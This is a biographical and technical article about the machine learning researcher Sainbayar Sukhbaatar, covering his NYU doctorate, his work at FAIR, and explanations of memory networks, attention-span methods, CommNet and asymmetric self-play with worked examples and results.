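# Sainbayar Sukhbaatar: career and research from New York University to Meta

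## Education, posts and collaborators

Sainbayar Sukhbaatar is a machine learning researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. He works on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by numerical weights that learn a skill by adjusting those weights on examples. His best-known early work is the end-to-end memory network of 2015, which learns for itself which stored sentences to read when it answers a question. He has since worked on how far back through a text a network should look, and on agents that invent their own signals or set their own tasks. More recently he has worked on language models, the networks behind chatbots, including models that learn from their own scoring of their answers. Nearly all of this is joint work, much of it with co-authors from his student years.

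### Tokyo and New York

Sukhbaatar took a bachelor's degree in engineering and then a master's at the University of Tokyo, according to his Meta AI staff profile. He went on to complete a doctorate in computer science at New York University (NYU) in May 2018. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Elements of Intelligence* (Sukhbaatar, 2018), he looks back on five years of doctoral work, so he must have started around 2013.

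Sukhbaatar did his doctorate in NYU's CILVR lab (Computational Intelligence, Learning, Vision, and Robotics), which his adviser, the computer vision researcher Rob Fergus, had founded with Yann LeCun in 2009. In September 2013 Fergus and LeCun also helped to found Facebook AI Research, still known as FAIR. Fergus kept his professorship and, according to Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*, worked at Facebook for six years. For most of Sukhbaatar's doctorate, his adviser therefore also worked at the company that would later hire him.

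Sukhbaatar did more than one internship at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and the colleagues he thanks from his time there include Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Armand Joulin, Tomas Mikolov and Soumith Chintala. On the 2015 memory network paper, he is the only author with a university address, while Arthur Szlam, Jason Weston and Fergus all list FAIR. He had therefore begun working with Facebook researchers at least three years before he finished at NYU. His dissertation links to code for its four papers, and the code for two of them, including the memory network paper, is in Facebook's public repository. He also interned at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, under Volodymyr Mnih, whose game-playing networks he cites among the field's successes.

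Szlam's part in all this is easy to miss, since he was neither the adviser nor on the committee. Sukhbaatar calls him integral to all the research in the thesis and recalls "countless hours arguing about ideas". The author lists bear this out. Szlam and Fergus are the only two people who share all four of the papers behind the thesis with Sukhbaatar, who is first author on every one:

- a 2015 paper on MazeBase, a set of small grid games for testing learning agents, with Szlam, Gabriel Synnaeve, Chintala and Fergus;
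- the end-to-end memory network, also 2015, with Szlam, Weston and Fergus;
- a 2016 paper on agents that learn to communicate, with Szlam and Fergus;
- a 2018 paper on an agent that plays a game against itself, with Zeming Lin, Ilya Kostrikov, Synnaeve, Szlam and Fergus.

Weston sat on the thesis committee with Kyunghyun Cho and Joan Bruna. He was an obvious choice because the memory chapter starts from one of his models. Cho, who had helped introduce attention mechanisms to machine translation a few years earlier, read the manuscript in the most detail.

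### The argument of the thesis

By 2018 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had come close to human performance on some image classification tasks, and similar networks could transcribe speech, translate and play games. Because the method worked on such varied tasks, Sukhbaatar thought it might extend to the rest of intelligence. He focused on three "elements of intelligence" that it did not yet handle satisfactorily. An agent needs memory because it must remember what each side has said to hold a sensible conversation. It needs communication to cooperate with others, as self-driving cars might at a junction with poor visibility. It also needs intrinsic motivation, a drive to learn about its surroundings without external rewards, which babies show when they learn to grasp things. He does not present these as a complete list.

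Sukhbaatar's most developed comparison with the brain matches kinds of human memory to parts of a network. The activity inside a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and keeps a running summary, resembles short-term memory because it holds little and fades fast. The weights resemble the memory of how to ride a bicycle, which forms by repetition and lasts, but which nobody can consult like a diary. He found no good counterpart for the memory of yesterday's events or the plot of a book. A computer can easily record events, but finding the relevant one later is hard. Weston's memory network had solved this only partly, because during training somebody had to specify which records to look up and in what order. Sukhbaatar calls the comparison with the brain loose, and none of the mathematics depends on it.

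The memory and communication chapters share a more technical idea, which depends on how networks learn. The standard method is backpropagation. The network produces an answer, a formula measures the error, and the algorithm works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This requires every step between the weights and the error to be smooth, so that a tiny change in a weight makes a tiny change in the result. Backpropagation can't work through a step in which the network picks one record out of fifty, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the choice the same but sometimes switches it to a different record.

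Soft attention gives every stored item a weight and reads out the weighted average instead of picking one item, so one might count for 80 percent and the others share the rest. Because the average changes smoothly with the weights, the network can learn where to attend from its final errors alone. Sukhbaatar applies the same idea to communication. If agents exchange lists of continuous numbers instead of discrete symbols, the error can flow back through the messages, and backpropagation can train the separate networks as, in effect, one large network. In both chapters, he replaces what looks like a discrete choice with a graded quantity, so nobody has to label the right choice.

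### Learning from reward

That technique does not work for intrinsic motivation, because the agent's feedback comes from its environment, which is not a differentiable function. The thesis instead uses reinforcement learning, training by trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. At each step the agent observes a state, its policy (the network that chooses actions) assigns a probability to every possible action, and the agent samples one. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode.

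Sukhbaatar uses a simple algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE, and his derivation of it is short enough to follow. Take an episode with a single step. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, r(a) for the reward, and ∇ for the rate of change as the weights vary. The expected reward is the sum, over all actions, of π(a|s) times r(a). Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the rate of change is the sum of ∇π(a|s) times r(a). Now multiply and divide each term by π(a|s). Since ∇π divided by π equals ∇ log π, the result is

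∇E[r(a)] = E[r(a) · ∇ log π(a|s)]

where E stands for the average over actions drawn from the policy itself. That last point is what makes the formula useful. The agent can estimate the right-hand side just by acting and noting what it earns, with no model of how the environment works. Over a longer episode, each action gets credit for all the reward that comes after it.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, since a poor action can happen to precede a good outcome. He reduces the noise in the usual way, by training the network to also predict the expected reward from the current state and subtracting that prediction from the actual reward. An action then becomes more likely only if the reward was higher than predicted.

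A test in Sukhbaatar's thesis shows a weakness of REINFORCE. It uses StarCraft, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build a base and fight. The learning algorithms of the time couldn't play a full game, so Sukhbaatar used two smaller tasks from it. In one, the agent starts with four workers and has 200 steps, a little over three minutes of play, to produce as many marines as it can. To produce a marine, it must mine enough minerals, build a barracks, wait for the building to be completed and then train the marine there. The agent gets one point per marine, given at the end. An agent that starts by acting at random will seldom complete that sequence, and until it does, REINFORCE has no reward to learn from. The practical argument for intrinsic motivation is that an agent that had already explored what it can do in the game, without needing a reward from the game, would have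 a much better start.

The other part is combat, which is difficult because it requires quick control. In one match-up, the agent controls a fast, weakly armored unit that shoots from a distance, and its stronger enemy has to come close to attack. The agent wins by running away while its weapon recharges, turning to fire, and running again. The memory chapter also includes StarCraft experiments, along with tests on MazeBase and question answering, so some of the same small environments appear in more than one chapter. The thesis combines four papers, but they fit together fairly well.

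### At FAIR

Sukhbaatar joined FAIR as a research scientist after his doctorate, so in mid-2018 at the earliest. His Meta AI profile gives this order of events but no starting date. It describes his main interest as deep learning algorithms "with reasoning and memory capabilities". His thesis also covered memory, but with communication and motivation rather than reasoning.

The change has a lot to do with language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers usually train one first on huge amounts of raw text (pretraining) and then on narrower material that teaches it to follow instructions and to reason (post-training). Sukhbaatar's output grew sharply as these models came to dominate the field. His page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, links to 32 of his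 papers up to August 2025, including 28 from 2023 or later and 14 from 2024 alone. The page understates his early output because it omits three of the four thesis papers, but that doesn't explain such a steep rise.

Weston worked with Sukhbaatar in both periods. After the memory network and the thesis committee, the two were co-authors on a December 2022 paper with Dexter Ju and Stephen Roller, and on a 2023 paper by Adolphs, Gao, Xu and colleagues that introduced a training method called the CRINGE loss. Ordinary training treats every text as an example to imitate. The CRINGE loss adds a comparatively small number of examples of what the model should not write. The group tried it on making output safer and avoiding contradictions, among other tasks. Much of Sukhbaatar's later work addresses the same problem of how to tell a model which of its possible answers are better.

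Fergus left for DeepMind, spent five years there as a research director, and returned in 2025 to replace Joelle Pineau as head of FAIR. In April 2025, Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* on doubts about the lab's future, which Pineau's resignation had increased. Meta described the situation as a new beginning. By then, the company was putting most of its money and attention into commercial language models.

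Two reorganisations followed within months. At the end of June, Mark Zuckerberg announced in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that FAIR would move into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, founder of the data-labeling company Scale AI. In August Meta split that organisation into four groups. FAIR remained the core research unit, alongside groups for large models, product research and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). FAIR was to develop new ideas for large-scale training as the company needed them. LeCun, FAIR's co-founder and by then Meta's chief AI scientist, now reported to Wang, and later left Meta to found AMI Labs. Fergus leads FAIR's longer-term research within the new structure, according to AI Engineer's *AI research laboratory*.

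Sukhbaatar's doctoral adviser now heads research at the laboratory where he works, and the laboratory's assignment is close to what he was already doing. His latest documented affiliation is from January 2026, when *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) listed him and Weston at "FAIR at Meta". It proposes using a finished, well-trained model early in the training of a new one, to rewrite raw text and grade what the new model produces, so that safety and accuracy do not have to wait until post-training. Six of the paper's fourteen authors share an equal-contribution mark. Sukhbaatar is not among them, whereas he was listed first on all the thesis papers.

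## Memory and attention, from memory networks to transformers

Sukhbaatar's longest-running line of work is on how neural networks find relevant information in text they have already processed. It began with the end-to-end memory network of 2015, which fixed a practical problem in an earlier design, and continued at FAIR with changes to the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

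### The original memory network

In *Memory Networks*, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) wanted a network that could read a short story and answer questions about it. Recurrent networks did badly at this because their running summaries of the text hold so little. A memory network instead stores each sentence in its own slot and looks up the relevant ones.

In one story, Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk there and goes to the bathroom. The question is "Where is the milk now?" The network scores every stored sentence for how well it matches the question and selects the highest-scoring one, "Joe left the milk". It then scores the sentences again, against both the question and that first sentence, and selects "Joe travelled to the office". From the question and these two sentences, it picks a one-word answer, "office".

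Both lookups are hard choices, which backpropagation can't pass through, so Weston and colleagues relied on labels. Their training data marked the sentences that supported each answer, and training pushed the scores of those sentences above the others by a set margin. A simulator that writes the stories can also mark these sentences automatically. With ordinary text, somebody would have to mark them by hand, and for a task like predicting the next word it isn't clear what they would mark.

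### How the end-to-end version reads

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the hard choice with soft attention. Their network learns a vector, a list of numbers, for every word in its vocabulary, and in the simplest version it represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. It does this twice for each stored sentence, with two different sets of word vectors. The first result, m_i, is for matching sentence i against the question. The second, c_i, is what the network gets when it reads that sentence. The question becomes a vector u in the same way. The network then goes through these steps:

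1. It scores each sentence by the dot product u·m_i (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results).
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: p_i = exp(u·m_i) / Σ_j exp(u·m_j).
3. It reads out the weighted sum o = Σ p_i c_i.
4. It replaces u with u + o and returns to step 1. Each round is a "hop", and the question-answering networks usually make three.
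5. After the last hop it multiplies u by a final matrix and applies another softmax, which gives every possible answer a probability.

For the question "Where is the milk?", the network might give the sentences "John took the milk", "John moved to the hallway" and "Sandra went back to the bathroom" scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two-thirds of what the network reads comes from the first sentence.

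That sentence doesn't contain the answer, though. The hallway appears only in the second sentence, which doesn't mention milk, so the question alone gives that sentence little weight. After the first hop, u also contains much of "John took the milk", so the network can now give more weight to sentences about John. If the new scores were 1, 3 and 0, the weights would be about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04, and the second read would mostly retrieve the hallway.

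A trained network did roughly this on a similar five-sentence story. At the first hop, it put a weight of 0.88 on the sentence where John takes the milk. At the second, it put 1.00 on the same sentence, and at the third, it put 1.00 on the sentence where he moves to the hallway. Hops evidently don't correspond one-to-one with facts, since the network used two of them on one sentence.

Adding up word vectors loses the order of the words, so the authors weighted each word according to its place in the sentence. A weighted sum of the sentences also loses their order, so they gave the network a learned vector for each position in the story, counting back from the question. This let it distinguish John's latest move from an earlier one.

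Because the network no longer makes hard choices, it needs only questions and answers to learn from. But some training runs failed badly depending on the random starting weights, so the authors trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. They also found that leaving the softmax out of the memory steps at first, then putting it back once progress stalled, sometimes helped. On one task this cut the error from over 50 percent to 1.6 percent.

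### Twenty small tests

The main test was bAbI, a set of twenty question-answering tasks from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) generated the tasks from a simulated world much like a text adventure game, in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. Each task checks one skill, such as combining two facts, counting, handling "no longer", or finding a route between rooms. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a human reader can get every question right. The tasks were kept this simple so that a failure on one would identify a particular missing skill.

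The data includes labels for the supporting sentences. The original memory network used them in training, while the end-to-end network did not. A network fails a task if it gets more than 5 percent of the questions wrong.

| Network | Uses the labels? | Mean error and tasks failed, 1,000 training examples per task | Mean error and tasks failed, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original memory network, improved version | Yes | 6.7%, 4 failed | 3.2%, 2 failed |
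| End-to-end memory network, version with lowest mean error | No | 12.4%, 11 failed | 4.2%, 3 failed |
| Original design with a word-overlap rule in place of labels | No | 40.2%, 18 failed | 39.2%, 17 failed |
| LSTM, a common recurrent network | No | 51.3%, 20 failed | 36.4%, 16 failed |

With 1,000 examples, training without the labels roughly doubled the error, though the network still did far better than any other trained without them. Ten times as much data closed most of the gap. The 4.2 percent comes from a larger network with an extra non-linear step after each hop, and the best of the simpler versions reached 6.6 percent. The larger network solved route finding, with 2.3 percent error against 31.9 percent for the network trained with labels. Several of the simpler versions had solved basic induction (Lily is a swan and white, Greg is a swan, so what color is Greg?), but the larger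 network got about half of those questions wrong.

The clearest evidence that extra hops help comes from questions that need two facts. When trained on 1,000 examples, a network with one hop got 62.0 percent of these questions wrong, while one with two hops got 15.6 percent wrong. Increasing the training set to 10,000 examples didn't help the one-hop network, which still got 62.0 percent wrong, but it reduced the two-hop network's error to 1.3 percent.

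Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried the network on language modelling, which lacks the labels the original design learned from. Each of the preceding words becomes a memory, and a constant vector replaces the question. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words, the memory network reached 111 against 115 for the best recurrent networks. On Text8, a larger sample of Wikipedia, it reached 147 against 154, though from a single training run. Most of the improvement on Text8 came from increasing the number of hops from two, which gave 187, to seven. The gains over the recurrent networks of the day were modest, and how the network achieved them is more interesting. Some hops looked only at the last few words, while others spread their attention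 over the whole memory.

### How close it is to a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Its basic reading step is almost the same as the memory network's, with a "query", "keys" and "values" in place of u, m_i and c_i. It takes dot products of the query with the keys, applies a softmax and returns the weighted sum of the values. Before the softmax, it also divides the dot products by the square root of the number of entries in each key, because large dot products push the softmax into a range where learning nearly stops. Both networks add what they read to what they had before and pass the sum to the next layer, and both need extra information about position.

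A memory network differs from a transformer mainly in having a single query, which starts as the question and is the only vector that changes from hop to hop. The stored sentences do not attend to each other. In a transformer's self-attention, every token produces its own query and attends to the other tokens, and every token's vector changes at every layer. By the second layer, the vector for "it" can contain information about the thing "it" refers to, and later queries can use that information. A transformer layer also runs several attention steps in parallel, called heads (eight in the original transformer), and then applies a small feed-forward network to each token separately. A memory network makes one read per hop and adds the result to the query, with little or no other processing between hops.

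The similarity doesn't show that the transformer came from the memory network. Vaswani and colleagues mention end-to-end memory networks in one sentence of their background section, as an earlier attention model that did well on simple question answering and language modelling. They don't say the transformer was developed from it, and they credit the practice of adding each layer's output to its input to other work. The 2015 paper describes the memory network as an extension of an attention-based translation system by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, which the transformer paper also cites, so the two designs at least share a source.

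Sukhbaatar's later papers go a little further. In *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) call self-attention similar to the memory access in the 2015 memory network. In *Not All Memories are Created Equal*, Sukhbaatar, Ju and colleagues (2021) write that memory-augmented networks, including their own, made it possible to store a lot of information and read it selectively, and that the transformer "took full advantage of this approach". That description of the mechanism is fair, but Sukhbaatar has a stake in the comparison, and it doesn't show what the transformer's designers had in mind.

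### Learning how far back to look

The 2015 paper had warned that soft lookups might not scale to larger memories, since every lookup touches every item. Transformers made this problem worse because each token looks up all the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. In 2019 Sukhbaatar, Edouard Grave, Piotr Bojanowski and Armand Joulin, all at FAIR, worked on this problem in models that predict text one character at a time, where a thousand tokens make up barely a paragraph.

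They noticed that some heads in a trained transformer looked only at the last few characters, while others used everything available. A standard transformer gives both kinds the same span, so much of the computation goes to waste. Their remedy was to let each head learn its own span, z. A sharp cut-off at z would be another hard choice, so they made it gradual, multiplying the attention on a character x steps back by

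m(x) = min(max((R + z − x)/R, 0), 1)

where R sets the length of the slope and was 32 in their experiments. With z at 100, a head sees everything up to 100 characters back at full strength and a character 116 back at half strength, and from 132 onwards it sees nothing. Training also charges a small penalty for each head's span, so a head keeps a long one only if its predictions improve enough to pay for it.

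Few attention heads used a long span. With a limit of 8,192 characters, four times what the fixed-span model could fit in memory, the average span in a 12-layer model was 314. In a similar model with half that limit, the spans of all heads in the lowest five layers shrank to the minimum, while a few in the upper layers grew to several thousand. On Text8, the larger 24-layer model scored 1.07 bits per character (lower is better), against 1.08 for Transformer-XL, the previous best, and used about 40 percent as much computation per prediction. The saving matters more than the tiny gain in accuracy. It is limited, however, because all the heads in a layer read from the same stored vectors, so the whole layer must keep them if even one head has a long span.

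A learned span still treats everything at the same distance alike, whether it is a character's name or a stray "the". Expire-Span, which Sukhbaatar built in 2021 with Szlam, Weston and four others, gives each memory its own expiry time. When a layer stores a vector h_i for token i, it also computes

e_i = L · σ(w·h_i + b)

where L is the longest time allowed, w and b are learned, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The memory stays for e_i steps and then fades out along the same kind of slope as before. Once its weight reaches zero it can never rise again, so the program can delete the memory for good. As before, training charges for length.

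In one test, an agent sees a red or blue object, walks down a corridor of up to 200 steps and must choose the door of the same color. An ordinary transformer has to store the whole walk, while Expire-Span can keep the color and drop the rest. In a harder test, the model had to say where two moving objects had last collided while showing a particular pair of colors, which might have happened thousands of frames earlier. With a maximum span of 16,000 steps, Expire-Span had an error rate of 52.2 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for adaptive span. At 64,000 steps, Expire-Span's error rate fell to 26.7 percent, whereas adaptive span ran out of computer memory at 32,000.

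The authors designed those tasks so that forgetting would help, and the results on real text were more mixed. Expire-Span set a record of 0.95 bits per character on enwik8, a Wikipedia benchmark. On a collection of books, it only matched adaptive span, but it used an average of 860 memories instead of 2,440.

The model kept "Egypt" in memory when processing a Wikipedia passage. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the word with "somewhere", the model quickly dropped it, but when they used "Humpty Dumpty" instead, the model kept it. This makes some sense, because rare names are likely to be useful later. But the expiry time depends only on the information available when the layer stores the memory, so a detail that seemed unimportant then may be gone when a question 10,000 words later depends on it.

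Long-context models now work at a larger scale and mostly avoid deleting stored text outright. According to *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026), many recent designs mix local windows for nearby text, some layers with full attention, recurrent components, and sparse modules in which each token attends to only part of the stored past. The adaptive-span heads learned a similar combination of local windows and a few far-reaching layers. DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, handles a million tokens by alternating two kinds of compressed attention, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. It merges the stored keys and values of neighboring tokens, shrinking them by a factor of 4 to 128 according to vLLM, whose software runs such models. At a million tokens, the larger version needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the storage that its predecessor,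 V3.2, needs. However, Raschka notes that older text is available to the model only in compressed form.

Models may also fail to use all of a long context. *BABILong* (2024) tested this by scattering facts from the old bAbI tasks through long, irrelevant text, and found that popular models of the time effectively used only 10 to 20 percent of their context.

Olga Golovneva, Tianlu Wang, Weston and Sukhbaatar worked on how attention finds the right passage in two papers. In *Contextual Position Encoding*, Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that transformers measure distance in tokens, so "the previous sentence" is never at a fixed distance. Their method gives each earlier token a gate between 0 and 1 and measures distance by adding up the gates along the way; if the gates open only at full stops, the model counts sentences. On a toy task of recalling the last stored bit, the error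 at distances longer than those in training fell from about 20 percent to 4.9 percent. On Wikipedia text, perplexity fell only slightly, from 23.81 to 23.46. *Multi-Token Attention* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. An attention score compares one query with one key, so a head can easily find "Alice" or "rabbit" but struggles to find the sentence that mentions both. The method blends each score with the scores of neighboring tokens and of a second head, so two nearby matches can reinforce each other. In a model with 880 million parameters, perplexity barely changed, from 11.25 to 11.09, but accuracy at retrieving six facts planted in a 4,000-token text rose from 31.9 to 67.0 percent. The method doesn't yet work with the optimized code that makes attention fast, which is a serious obstacle for models that read a million tokens.

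## Agents that communicate and set their own tasks

Much of Sukhbaatar's doctoral work besides the memory network deals with agents whose actions change what they observe next, whereas that network's answers have no effect on the story it is given.

### MazeBase

*MazeBase* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) introduced ten games played on a small grid with walls, water, switches, doors and blocks to push. The agent gets short sentences such as "Switch at [+3,0] with blue color" instead of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret images. The program generates a new layout for every game and can make the games gradually harder. The agent gets neither the rules nor a simulator, so it can search through future moves, as a chess program does, only if it learns to predict their results.

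The games require only simple reasoning, such as going to one goal if a switch is red and to another if it isn't. But after about ten million games of training, the best network, a memory network that started on easy versions, averaged a reward of −1.55, compared with an estimated optimum of −0.89. None of the networks could follow a new instruction made of familiar words. After training on "push the block to the left", they failed at "go to the left".

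The group also imitated three small StarCraft battles in MazeBase, trained a memory network on the imitations, and ran it in the real game without further training. It won the three battles 65, 96 and 72 percent of the time, compared with 80, 100 and 100 percent for a network trained in StarCraft. MazeBase's grid was evidently a usable substitute for StarCraft, at least for fights with two to four units. *TextWorld* (2018), which introduces an environment for text adventure games, describes MazeBase as possibly the framework most similar to its own.

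### Messages that backpropagation can train

Engineers usually design the signals between cooperating machines by hand. Soccer robots, for instance, might broadcast their position and their distance from the ball. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, let the agents work out their own signals. Their network, CommNet, works like this:

1. Each agent j turns what it observes into a hidden state h_j, a list of numbers.
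2. It receives the average of the other agents' hidden states, c_j = (1/(J − 1)) Σ h_k, where J is the number of agents and the sum covers every agent k except j.
3. It computes a new hidden state from its old one and the message, h_j ← f(h_j, c_j).
4. After one or more such exchanges, it turns its hidden state into a probability for each possible action and samples one.

If three agents had hidden states of 2, 4 and 9, each would receive the average of the other two, which is 6.5, 5.5 and 3 respectively. All agents use the same weights, and an average works for any number of senders, so agents can join or leave in the middle of a game. But a receiver can't tell who sent what unless the senders learn to include that information.

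Suppose car A's message should make car B brake. A small change in A's weights slightly changes A's hidden state, then the average that reaches B, and then the probability that B brakes. Backpropagation can therefore trace B's action back to A's weights and adjust them to improve the message. If A instead chose one symbol from a fixed list, backpropagation couldn't pass through that choice, just as it couldn't pass through the hard lookups in the original memory network. A team can still learn to use symbols through REINFORCE, by treating each symbol as another action. But A then learns only from the game's outcome, which also depends on what the other cars did.

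CommNet still needs REINFORCE in the games because the moves are discrete. REINFORCE determines which moves should become more likely, and backpropagation computes how the messages should change to make that happen.

In one simple test, the program draws five agents at random from a pool of 500. Each agent knows only its own number and must pull one of five levers. The score is the share of levers that at least one agent pulls. Random pulling scores about 0.67 on average, and agents that can't communicate can't do noticeably better. CommNet reached 0.94 when trained on reward and 0.99 when trained on the correct answers.

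The two main tests used MazeBase. In the traffic task, up to ten cars cross a four-way junction. Each car sees only the squares around it and can either advance or brake. A single collision within 40 steps counts as a failure. In the combat task, a team of five fights five programmed bots, which have the advantage of sharing everything they see.

| Communication | Traffic failures, simple network | Traffic failures, LSTM | Combat wins, simple network | Combat wins, LSTM |
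|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 9.4% | 34.2% | 44.3% |
| Discrete symbols | 15.8% | 8.4% | 29.1% | 46.4% |
| CommNet | 2.2% | 1.6% | 44.5% | 49.5% |

The traffic results are convincing because CommNet still succeeded about 90 percent of the time when the cars couldn't see each other at all. The combat results are weaker because CommNet's win rate with the LSTM had a standard deviation of 12.6 points over five training runs, far more than its lead over discrete symbols. On a harder traffic map with four connected junctions, CommNet failed 22.5 percent of the time, compared with 26.9 percent without communication, but this difference is also within the variation between runs.

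Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested CommNet on the bAbI questions, giving each sentence of the story its own agent. CommNet's mean error was 7.1 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for the memory network. This version is closer to a transformer than the memory network in one respect, because the agents for different sentences exchange information, though through a plain average instead of learned attention weights.

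People can't read the messages directly, since each is a list of 50 numbers. Most messages were close to zero, even when the sender's hidden state was not, so the cars seem to have learned to stay quiet most of the time. To interpret the others, the researchers ran the junction with only two cars and recorded the messages whenever one braked. Three clusters of messages matched particular positions of one car, and the other car tended to brake at places where the two might otherwise have collided. This explains only a few signals in a very simple situation.

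CommNet also assumes full cooperation. The agents train together as one large network and all receive the same reward. With ten cars on the road, a shared penalty for a collision doesn't identify the car that caused it. The design is also unsuitable for competing agents, because every agent broadcasts its hidden state to all the others.

### Learning when to communicate

In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar addressed both problems with a network called IC3Net. Each agent learns from its own reward and has a gate that either lets its hidden state into the average or blocks it. Opening the gate is a discrete choice, so REINFORCE trains it, while backpropagation still trains the message content.

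In one game, predators with limited vision look for a stationary prey, and both sides can broadcast messages. The prey earns reward only until a predator finds it, and it learned not to broadcast. The predators communicated almost all the time when their rewards rose with the number that reached the prey. When they had to divide the reward, they rarely communicated, and mainly before reaching the prey.

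IC3Net also did better than CommNet on the traffic task with no vision, succeeding 89.3 percent of the time against 54.3 percent on the medium map, and 72.4 percent against 50.2 percent on the hard one. However, Singh and colleagues fixed the gates open for these runs, so the improvement came from the individual rewards and not from learning when to communicate. CommNet's 54.3 percent is also much lower than the roughly 90 percent reported in the 2016 paper on what seems to be a similar junction, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

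Communication made things worse in a StarCraft task where ten units search for one enemy. CommNet found the enemy in 9.2 percent of games, while agents with individual rewards and no communication found it in 35.4 percent. The CommNet agents tended to gather and search together instead of spreading out. IC3Net reached 64.2 percent, though its results varied widely between runs. In a StarCraft battle, where staying together helps, CommNet and IC3Net performed about equally. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes CommNet as the foundation for later methods such as IC3Net.

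### Alice and Bob

All these agents learn from rewards built into the game. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues proposed a way for agents to practice without such rewards in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017, published at the ICLR conference in 2018). Two networks, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. Alice moves around, changes things and then stops. In the "reverse" version, Bob must return everything to how it was before Alice's turn. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped.

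Because Alice sets each task by doing it, nobody has to write a list of tasks or a description of them. The method only works, however, where the agent can undo its actions or the environment can reset. The rewards depend on t_A and t_B, the number of steps each takes:

R_B = −γt_B

R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A)

The constant γ keeps these rewards on a similar scale to those of the real task. In the MazeBase experiments, γ was 0.1, and Alice and Bob shared a limit of 80 steps. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps Alice left unused.

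Suppose Alice takes 10 steps to turn on a light and open a door, and Bob needs 25 to do the same. Bob gets −2.5 and Alice gets 0.1 × (25 − 10) = 1.5. Bob's reward rises with practice, and once Bob also needs only 10 steps, Alice gets nothing for that task and has to find another. If Bob fails a 10-step task, Alice gets 0.1 × (70 − 10) = 6. But if Alice spends 30 steps on a task that Bob fails, Alice gets 0.1 × (50 − 30) = 2, and at 40 steps Alice gets nothing. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, which is likely to be only slightly harder than those Bob has already learned.

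For small, predictable environments, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that this process can end only when Bob knows the fastest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could still earn more reward by taking the faster one and setting it as a task. The argument doesn't apply to neural networks that change in small steps, because Alice may never try the faster route. Carlos Florensa, David Held, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues suggested that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and his co-authors replied that this analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's behavior, which they thought unlikely in practice.

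To test whether the practice helps, they mixed self-play with attempts at a real task, which Bob performs alone for an ordinary reward:

- **MazeBase.** The agent starts in the dark and has to turn on the light, open a door with another switch and walk through to a flag. With self-play, it learned this much faster than by training on the task alone. In one run, Alice at first touched no objects, then one, and later two or three. When Alice moved at random instead, it never used more than one, and Bob learned more slowly.
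- **SwimmerGather.** A simulated worm with two joints must swim to green apples and avoid red bombs, neither of which are present during self-play. REINFORCE alone failed completely. With self-play, the worm earned rewards significantly earlier than with two leading exploration methods, VIME and SimHash, but its final score was about the same as SimHash's. Alice mostly swam in one direction, so Bob's practice was narrower than it should have been.
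- **StarCraft.** The task is marine production, where random play seldom earns anything. Bob's goal in self-play was to match Alice's number of units and buildings of each type and stock of minerals. Self-play greatly sped up learning and ended with more marines than a method that rewards the agent for reaching rarely visited states.

These comparisons count only attempts at the real task, not self-play. Self-play made up three-quarters of the training steps in one of the swimming experiments, so a comparison of total computation may look much less favorable.

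The benefit also depends on how closely self-play resembles the task. In the MazeBase test, the light is always off at the start of the real task, so Bob needs to learn to turn it on. If the light is usually on when a reverse game begins, Alice learns to turn it off and Bob learns to turn it back on, as the task requires. If it usually starts off, Bob learns to leave the room dark. The researchers varied the probability of a dark start from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the speed-up shrank as self-play became biased against the task. At 0.3, the reverse version worked well and the repeat version did poorly, so someone still has to choose a suitable version even though the reward is automatic.

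### Language models that write their own tasks

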